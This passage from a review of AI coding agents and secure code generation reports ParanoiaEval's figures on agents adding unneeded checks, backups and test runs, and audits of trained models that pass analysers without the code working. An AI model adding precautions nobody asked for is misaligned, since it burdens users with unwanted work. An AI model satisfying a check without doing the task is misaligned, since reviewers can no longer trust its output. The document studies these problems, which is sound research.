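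Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, tried to measure how common the problem is. They looked at changes that coding agents had made to real Python projects, keeping only those that passed the tests and were longer than the human developer's solution. Two language models judged why each change was longer and blamed excessive defence in 20–30% of cases. However, the researchers had instructed the judges to treat the human solution as optimal, so if the human had forgotten a necessary check and the agent had included it, the judges would have counted it as excessive.

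A better test would change the facts and see whether the agent's behaviour changes with them. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 200 pairs of tasks in 50 open-source projects. The two tasks in a pair differ by one fact, which determines whether a precaution is needed. In one pair, an agent has to replace an old way of counting bits with a newer Python function. In the first task, the project supports only Python versions that have the function, so a fallback for older versions is pointless. In the second, the code includes a note that another tool, built for an older version of Python, uses the same file, so a fallback has a purpose.

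They ran eight recent models three times on each task, and people checked a sample of the automatic judge's verdicts. Even with the deciding fact present, agents took unnecessary precautions in 11% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 59% for Claude Opus 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 21%. Averaged over the models, the results depended on the kind of fact:

| What makes the precaution unnecessary | Precaution taken without that fact | Precaution taken with it |
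|---|---|---|
| The failure can't happen in this project | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Somebody or something else already handles it | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| The user has said how much checking is enough | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user has accepted the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% |

The top row is closest to the question about `find_user`. It includes cases where only internal code supplies a value, or where the program's types already guarantee what a check would test. Those facts changed what agents did only slightly. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the precaution equally often whether or not it was pointless.

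Agents adjusted far more when the fact was in the user's request (the bottom two rows) than when it was mostly in the project's files (the top two). This suggests that agents can use a relevant fact when they are given it, and that much of the difficulty is in finding it or recognising that it matters. Luo and colleagues caution that the kind of fact and its location changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

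More capable agents were no more restrained than less capable ones. Ordinary tests would seldom have caught the unnecessary precautions, because 93% of the runs that contained them still completed the task. Twenty developers rated completed runs without knowing the judge's verdict. In the tasks where the failure couldn't happen, they would have accepted 78% of the restrained solutions without changes, but only 45% of the overcautious ones.

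ParanoiaEval counts needless backups and repeated test runs as well as checks in the code, so it isn't specific to security. It also measures only whether an agent avoids unnecessary precautions. Both tasks in a pair can be solved acceptably without the precaution, so an agent that never protected anything would score very well. A test of security judgement would also need tasks where leaving out the check lets an attack succeed.

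### Written rules for coding assistants

Developers can also give a coding assistant written rules about where to put its checks. Two published sets of instructions give nearly opposite advice.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its Claude models, says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overdo things and offers sample text for users who see this. The text tells the model to trust internal code and leave out error handling for situations that can't occur. It continues: "Only validate at system boundaries (user input, external APIs)."

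OpenSSF (2025), the open-source security foundation, published sample instructions for coding assistants that include "Always validate function arguments". An assistant that followed this literally would add a length check to `find_user` and every other helper. But OpenSSF also advises developers to copy only the relevant parts of its long sample, because the assistant may otherwise write extra or even incorrect code to stop attacks that can't happen.

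Both sets of rules would keep the parameterised query, so they differ mainly on repeated checks. Anthropic's rule is closer to the SEI's guidance on trust boundaries, but it depends on the model identifying the boundary correctly. If a second public page calls `find_user` without checking the length, a model that trusts internal code won't add the missing check. OpenSSF's rule guards against that mistake but clutters the code. OpenSSF describes its advice as based on expert opinion and the literature, and invites people to experiment.

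Anthropic has since moved away from detailed rules for its newest models. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, for models like Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic says newer models can rely on judgement and the surrounding code.

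ParanoiaEval gives a reason for caution about that judgement, because Opus 5, running in Claude Code, had the highest rate of unnecessary precautions of all eight models. This doesn't show that the shorter instructions were responsible, since nobody ran the same model with the longer ones. But an evaluation that checks only whether the agent completed the task would miss most of these unnecessary precautions.

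### Following a name into the log

Log injection shows why a rule about boundaries isn't enough. Suppose the website keeps a record of profile views, with the logging code in a separate file:

```python
# web.py
def profile_page(request, db):
    name = request.args.get("name", "")
    if not 1 <= len(name) <= 64:
        return "Please enter a name of 1 to 64 characters.", 400
    record_view(name)
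    return render_profile(find_user(db, name))

# audit.py
def record_view(name):
    log.info("viewed profile: " + name)
```

A visitor can send a name made up of `alice`, a line break and `viewed profile: bob`. The request passes the length check and adds what looks like a second entry to the log, for a profile view that never happened. An attacker could use such false entries to blame someone else or to hide a real break-in.

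In `record_view`, `name` looks like an ordinary value. To recognise the danger, a model writing that function has to find the caller in `web.py`, trace the name to a stranger's browser and detect that the length check allows line breaks. It may also need to check the site's configuration, because some logging systems already make line breaks harmless. The repair takes a single line and is easy to write once the model has recognised that it is needed, but the facts that show the need can be in three files. Livshits observes that security repairs are often short, with most of those in one large collection only a line or two long.

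Almost every model fails on log injection in CWEval, even though the flaw fits inside one function, so tracing data isn't the only obstacle. The models' training data probably contained too few examples of the defence, since CodeGen-2B stopped making most of these mistakes after training on some examples. In a larger project, a model would need to have learned the defence and also trace the data to the place that requires it.

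"Validate at the boundary" covers only some defences. A length check depends on what earlier code has guaranteed, so it belongs where the data enters. Making text safe depends on where the text is going, so it belongs in the code that writes the log line, builds the page or runs the query. For example, `record_view` should remove line breaks before writing to the log, even though only internal code calls it. A model that had learned to omit all checks from internal code would leave this out, while one that had learned to add checks everywhere would also include the unnecessary length check.

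Researchers have begun to study how the surrounding code affects security. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) presents CASE-Bench, a benchmark that varies which parts of a project a model receives and marks the parts relevant to security. According to the paper, even harmless context can mislead a model, so more context isn't always better. The useful context is presumably the specific caller or setting that determines whether an extra check is needed.

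### What a training example would have to contain

Whether `find_user` needs its own length check depends on facts outside it:

| What surrounds `find_user` | Length check inside it |
|---|---|
| Only `profile_page` calls it, after checking the length | Unnecessary |
| A second public page calls it without a check | Needed, unless the page adds one |
| Other companies use it in programs its author has never seen | Sensible |
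| Only a test calls it, with three fixed names | Unnecessary |

The function's text is the same in all four cases. A training set with only the function would therefore contain contradictory examples, and a model could at best learn how often such functions have a check.

A useful training example would have to include the callers, or at least a reliable statement of what they guarantee. It would also need to identify where each value comes from, where it goes and any protection the framework already provides. Some facts would have to be in words, because code can't show who will deploy a program or what an attacker might want from it. The answer should give the right code and the reason for each check it includes or omits. Pairs like ParanoiaEval's, in which changing one fact changes the right answer, would make it hard for a model to succeed by always adding the check or always leaving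 it out.

No published training dataset appears to label unnecessary security checks in this way. Collections of real vulnerability fixes mostly show developers adding defences. ProSec's ordinary pairs teach a model to leave out a web defence in a command-line program, but web and command-line programs do different jobs, so the model can tell them apart from the task alone.

*CatchAll* (2026) comes closer in its use of context. It describes a system that writes error handling using information from the rest of the project, and a collection of 120,000 error-handling blocks from 3,200 Android projects. The collection shows where developers handled errors, but it doesn't label pointless handling or record where they were right to leave it out.

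ParanoiaEval labels unnecessary precautions, and its tasks, reference solutions and judging rules are public. But training on them would spoil the benchmark as a test, and only 50 of its 200 pairs concern failures that a project has already ruled out. Making more pairs is slow, because two experts had to check each one and confirm that the deciding fact settles the question. There is plenty of raw material, however. Luo and colleagues started from 18,922 real sessions with coding agents, in which experts confirmed 5,574 stretches of work where an agent had taken more precautions than the evidence justified.

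## Do the reported gains hold up when tested again?

Most results so far come from the methods' developers, who often tested with an analyser that had also shaped the training data. Three later studies retested some of these methods under stricter conditions. The older methods lost most of their advantage when the code also had to work, and they often left a model worse than before. Training did less damage to newer models, but a model without this training could match most of the gains by writing several drafts.

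### Changing the wording of the request

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) audited three methods, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. SVEN and SafeCoder train a model on real vulnerability fixes, while PromSec leaves the model unchanged and revises the request. In PromSec, a language model writes a program and an analyser scans it. If the analyser finds a flaw, a separate neural network repairs the program, and the language model turns the repaired version into a new request. The cycle repeats until the analyser finds no flaws or a limit on rounds is reached.

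The researchers first kept each method's original security test and changed only the text around the task. Some versions were more casual, some had fewer comments, and others contradicted good security practice.

| Share of outputs judged secure | Original wording | Casual wording | Contrary advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 94% | 85% | 81% |
| SafeCoder | 89% | 86% | 81% |
| PromSec | 88% | 90% | 95% |

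The casual wording is the fairer test, because a model that follows bad advice is at least following the request. Even with the bad advice, SVEN and SafeCoder stayed well above the rates for models without security training, which were 59% in SVEN's original test and 59–70% in SafeCoder's. More than half of the gain therefore seems to have remained. The models without security training might also have done worse with the new wording, but the audit didn't test them.

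PromSec's score rose with every change and reached 98% when the researchers added code that did nothing. They suggest that confusing input triggers more rounds of repair. They also suspected that PromSec was learning to satisfy the analyser without producing useful programs, so they then tested whether the code worked.

### Programs that pass the scan but don't run

For this they used CodeSecEval, a benchmark of 180 Python tasks covering 44 types of flaw, with tests for both function and security. The paper calculates its rates over 670 expected outputs, ten for each of 67 tasks:

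| Share of expected outputs | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL finds no flaw | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Bandit finds no flaw | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o finds no flaw | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Passes the functional and security tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Doesn't work | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

CodeQL's secure rates are 7 to 21 times as high as the rates from the tests, but the tests count only programs that are both secure and working, and CodeQL isn't designed to check whether a program works. Much of the difference comes from broken code, not from flaws that CodeQL missed, although Tessa and colleagues describe it as an overestimate of security. The abstract also says that 37–60% of the "secure" outputs didn't work, but the table gives those figures as shares of all expected outputs. The abstract's description is roughly right for PromSec, because nearly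 all of its programs passed CodeQL.

One PromSec program, meant to read data from a web request, crashed because it treated the request as the wrong kind of object, yet CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all passed it. Another was supposed to define a function that creates a private key. It created a sound 2,048-bit key but never defined the function, so it failed the tests. A developer could fix the second program in a minute, but both count equally as failures in the score.

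The researchers also calculated a stricter rate, counting only programs that passed CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the tests. A single false alarm fails a program under this rule, and GPT-4o flagged most programs. Yet the published rates, 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec, are higher than those from the tests alone. That is impossible if every program counted also passed the tests. The rates for SVEN and SafeCoder almost exactly match those from GPT-4o alone, so the calculation probably left out the tests.

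The audit's best-known result, that only 3–17% of outputs were secure and working after rewording, comes from this combined rate. With contrary advice, the rate rose to 9.3% for SVEN and 17.6% for PromSec. With casual wording, it fell to 3.4% for SVEN and 4.3% for SafeCoder but hardly changed for PromSec. On the tests alone, the rates were lower, between 1.3% and 4.8% for every method and both kinds of wording. The fall was partly because the models often wrote nothing. SafeCoder produced code for 73% of the original requests but only 46% of the casual ones.

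Few of the programs were both secure and working on either set of figures. But this part of the audit also has no model without security training for comparison, so it can't show whether the training helped. SVEN ran on CodeGen and SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B, both several generations old, and those models might have done just as badly without the training.

### Before and after, on the same tasks

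In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) made the missing comparison by testing the same three methods and CodeGuard+, which steers a model as it generates code, on 2,341 Python tasks. They used five open-weight models and two commercial ones, though only PromSec could run on the commercial models. They checked each program with three analysers and a set of functional tests.

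CodeQL passed nearly every program, including those from the untrained models, so training could barely raise the pass rate. For most models, pass rates were about 25 percentage points lower with two other analysers, Bearer and Bandit. That difference is presumably the basis for the paper's statement that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of flaws.

A check by hand gave a much worse result. The researchers examined a sample of programs that the model Mistral-7B had written with SVEN, and found flaws in 21 of the 42 in their results table. CodeQL caught two of the flawed programs, Bandit three and Bearer nine. Two large language models caught 20 and 21, but only because they flagged nearly every program, 38 in one case and all 42 in the other.

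Some of the missed flaws are debatable. In one example, the task is to run a backup script that the caller names and record the result. The researchers count running the script without checking it for malicious commands as a vulnerability. But the function's purpose is to run the script. Doing so is dangerous only if an attacker can choose or alter the script, which can't be determined from the function's code alone.

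The results on working code are clearer. On BigCodeBench, the set of 1,140 tasks that came with its own tests, every method except CodeGuard+ lowered the share of programs that were both secure and working. With PromSec, GPT-3.5's share fell from 32% to 24%, because the share of programs that worked fell from 51% to 32%. The other set is weaker evidence because its tests may have rejected valid alternatives. A language model wrote them from a single reference solution per task, and GPT-4o passed only 9% of them.

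Much of the damage was to programs that had needed no repair. The next table counts only programs that the untrained model had written both securely and correctly for BigCodeBench, and shows how many stopped working:

| | SVEN | SafeCoder | CodeGuard+ | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B (2023) | 69% | 73% | 34% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 72% | 84% | 9% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (2024) | 59% | 28% | 40% | 70% |
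| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (2024) | 34% | 21% | 17% | 77% |

The researchers also read 183 of DeepSeek-Coder's programs that originally worked but had a security flaw. Under one of the four methods, these programs became "secure" but stopped working. In 78% of them, the new version just left out the vulnerable code. Others were nonsense, such as one word repeated over and over. The methods also added flaws to about 4% of the originally secure programs on BigCodeBench and 7% on the other set.

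SVEN and SafeCoder did less harm to the two models from 2024 than to the two from 2023. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the difference is a reason not to assume that these methods would harm a current model as much.

### Training a current model

The October 2026 review *Beyond Passing Tests* includes experiments on two versions of Gemma 4, an open-weight model that Google released in 2026. The versions have 31 and 26 billion parameters. The study trained each of them in three ways:

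- fine-tuning on solutions that passed their tests and triggered no analyser warnings
- preference training on pairs of working solutions, in which the better one had fewer warnings
- reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for passing the tests without warnings

The main comparison was with the untrained model, which wrote four drafts of each program. An automatic selection step discarded drafts that failed the examples in the request, then chose the one with the fewest weighted warnings. The trained models also got four drafts, so any remaining difference shows what training added. Each cell gives the larger version's result first:

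| | Programs with a security warning | Secure and working, CWEval | Secure and working, BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one draft | 45%, 49% | 49%, 47% | 33%, 30% |
| Untrained, best of four | 36%, 38% | 55%, 50% | 40%, 37% |
| Fine-tuning | 32%, 31% | 54%, 56% | 37%, 38% |
| Preference training | 28%, 30% | 55%, 56% | 39%, 36% |
| Reinforcement learning | 28%, 29% | 56%, 53% | 38%, 39% |

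Training reduced the number of analyser warnings much more than picking the best of four drafts did. On CWEval and BaxBench, which attack the finished programs, the difference between each trained model and the best of four drafts was no larger than chance could explain. The models had learned to avoid code that the analysers flag, but this did little to protect their programs from attack.

These three methods aimed to improve code in general, and a method designed for security might do better, so the study also compared 66 published techniques, 29 of them for security, on the larger Gemma model. The security techniques included SafeCoder and two systems trained with reinforcement learning, PurpCode and SecCoderX. Compared with the best of about four drafts from the untrained model, 23 of the 29 produced fewer warnings from CyberSecEval's analyser. Only six had a higher secure-and-working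 rate on CWEval, and all six leads were within the margin of error.

That disappointing result doesn't show that security training is useless. Most of the trained models wrote one draft per task, so a model that equalled the best of four would cost far less to run. Of the ten training methods, some of which targeted speed or readability, seven beat a single draft from an untrained model on everything they aimed to improve, and three beat the best of two. The margin of error on CWEval was typically about six points. PurpCode and SecCoderX had reported smaller gains than that, so the comparison could neither confirm nor refute them.

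Training didn't cause the collapse in working code that Dai and colleagues found. The larger Gemma model lost 8 to 11 points on HumanEval+, a version of the HumanEval problems with more tests. But on problems from programming contests held after July 2026, which the model can't have seen in training, it solved 27–28% before and after this training. The HumanEval+ loss may mean that training disturbed memorised answers. It may also be partly chance, since a model that starts at 96% has much more room to fall than to rise. Every training method in this experiment used tests to select or reward working code, which probably helped prevent a collapse.

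We can therefore infer little about current models from the very low rates in the 2026 audit. Untrained Gemma 4 wrote secure, working code for nearly half of CWEval's tasks, and the best closed models in the study reached 73–75%. The difference between models was much larger than any gain Gemma made from training. Current models still need to be tested for security and function together, on a test that played no part in the training. Many studies still don't meet this standard. Of the 737 results the review collected, 28% lack any report of whether the code still worked.

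In existing projects, too, models still produce working code much more often than secure code. On SusVibes, where agents add features to real software, the leading models' task pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points higher for functional tests than for security tests.

### Surface patterns or something that transfers?

Tessa and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods they audited teaches a model why code is secure. They say models trained with SVEN and SafeCoder learn to associate certain wordings with certain tokens, so the methods work less well on unfamiliar requests. They also argue that researchers encourage this by measuring security and function separately, because a method can then score well by avoiding whatever looks like a flaw.

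One of their results for SVEN fits this account well. SVEN also has a prefix trained to produce vulnerable code. Contrary advice made the secure prefix less secure, but it raised the vulnerable prefix's secure rate from 35% to 46%. Both rates moved toward the untrained model's 59%, as one would expect if the prefixes had simply lost some of their influence.

A defender of training can reply that it still had an effect, since SVEN and SafeCoder kept more than half of their gains on their own security tests. People also write different code when the instructions change, and that doesn't mean they have learned only surface patterns. A defender can also point to newer methods that neither audit covered, such as SecPI. Its training on Python problems improved code in other languages, and training on one kind of flaw appeared to help with another.

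The models' internal activity also provides some evidence that they represent more than wording. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes MoC, a method that trains a simple detector for each type of flaw on a model's internal activity. When a detector fires, MoC adjusts that activity to make secure code more likely. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this raised the share of outputs that passed CodeQL from 77% to 86% and slightly improved the score on ordinary problems. The model's activity evidently contains some information about whether the code it is writing is vulnerable.

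A sceptic can answer that such a detector may also rely on surface features, as the classifier that only counted words did. MoC also needs a separate detector for each flaw, whereas a model that understood the principle should need only one. SecPI's gains could come from a general habit of looking for threats.

The Gemma results suggest that much of the gain comes simply from training a model to write more often the secure code it could already write some of the time. If at least one of four drafts from the untrained model is usually secure, the model can improve without learning a new principle. How well the gain holds up when the wording changes would then depend on how varied the training examples were, and SVEN's small set covers few types of flaw.

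The evidence favours the view that SVEN and SafeCoder teach models surface patterns, because their gains shrank when requests were reworded and mostly disappeared when the code had to work. The question is still open for methods that train on reasoning. A good test would give one current model reworded requests before and after training, and run exploit tests on all the code it writes. Tessa and colleagues reworded the requests but didn't test the untrained models, and Dai and colleagues tested the untrained models only with the original wording.

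### Enforcing rules while the model writes

A rival approach is to enforce security during generation, so that it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. In constrained decoding, a program called the decoder checks the possible next tokens against a set of rules before choosing one. If a rule forbids a token, its probability becomes zero. The probability of every other token becomes

*p*(token) / Σ *p*(permitted tokens)

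so that the permitted tokens again add up to 100%. For `find_user`, a rule could forbid adding anything to the text of a database command. Suppose the model gives the plus sign a probability of 70%. The decoder removes it, and the remaining 30% is scaled up to 100%. Rewording the request can't get around the rule, because the decoder applies it whatever the request says.

However, a rule may take effect too late. By the time the model reaches the plus sign, it may already have written a command that ends in `WHERE name = '`, with the name to follow. Without the plus sign, the command has no closing quotation mark, so it doesn't work, although an attacker can't exploit it. The decoder can reduce this problem by writing several drafts in parallel and dropping those that can no longer satisfy the rules.

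CodeGuard+ works roughly like this, and also adds security advice to the request. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, it was the only one of the four methods that clearly improved any model's secure-and-working rate. The rate rose for CodeLlama and Mistral but fell for DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder. CodeGuard+ also had an advantage, because the researchers chose its rules after scanning the untrained model's code for flaws and corrected faulty indentation in most of its CodeLlama and Mistral programs before testing them. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that, in the developers' own results, the method lowered the share of working Llama3-8B programs from 82% to 72%.

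These results are weak evidence about how well rules for whole classes of flaw would work, because CodeGuard+ has separate rules for each of its 91 tasks. In one failure, Qwen2.5-Coder had written a safe program that copied a spreadsheet, but with CodeGuard+ it pasted the file names into a system command, which would let an attacker add commands of their own. A general ban on building system commands from text would have prevented this.

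General rules would work best when the danger is visible in a single line of code. They could ban queries built by pasting strings together, unsafe YAML loaders and RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits. They could also require every logged value to pass through a function that removes line breaks, which would prevent log injection. Some libraries already enforce such rules, including Python's library for login tokens.

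Rules about individual lines can't catch flaws that depend on facts outside those lines. A query for a neighbour's home address looks the same whether or not the visitor is allowed to see it, so no rule about queries can catch a missing authorisation check. Whether `find_user` needs its own length check can't be determined by such a rule either, so the rule would have to require the check everywhere or nowhere.

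RobGen, a method described in the same review, is a less strict version that estimates where a check belongs instead of requiring one everywhere. A small classifier predicts whether the next line should begin a check. If so, and if `if` is already among the model's three most likely tokens, the decoder raises its probability. With a small DeepSeek model writing Java, this cut the share of outputs that GPT-4o judged less robust than a reference solution from 42% to 29%. The share of programs that worked rose slightly. But the robustness measure counts only programs less robust than the reference, so it wouldn't reveal needless checks.

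Strict rules would also block some legitimate programs. A database console, for example, has to run whatever command its user types. Someone must therefore decide where to allow exceptions, which again requires knowing who will use the program. The decoder also needs the model's token probabilities, so Dai and colleagues couldn't run CodeGuard+ on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Enforcement also takes extra time. A decoder that enforced TypeScript's type rules more than halved compilation errors but made generation about 39% slower on average.

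Developers could combine enforcement with training. If a model had learned to use placeholders, the rule would seldom have to block a plus sign, so it would rarely force the model to write a broken line. The rule would still block the plus sign when an unusual request led the model to revert to it.
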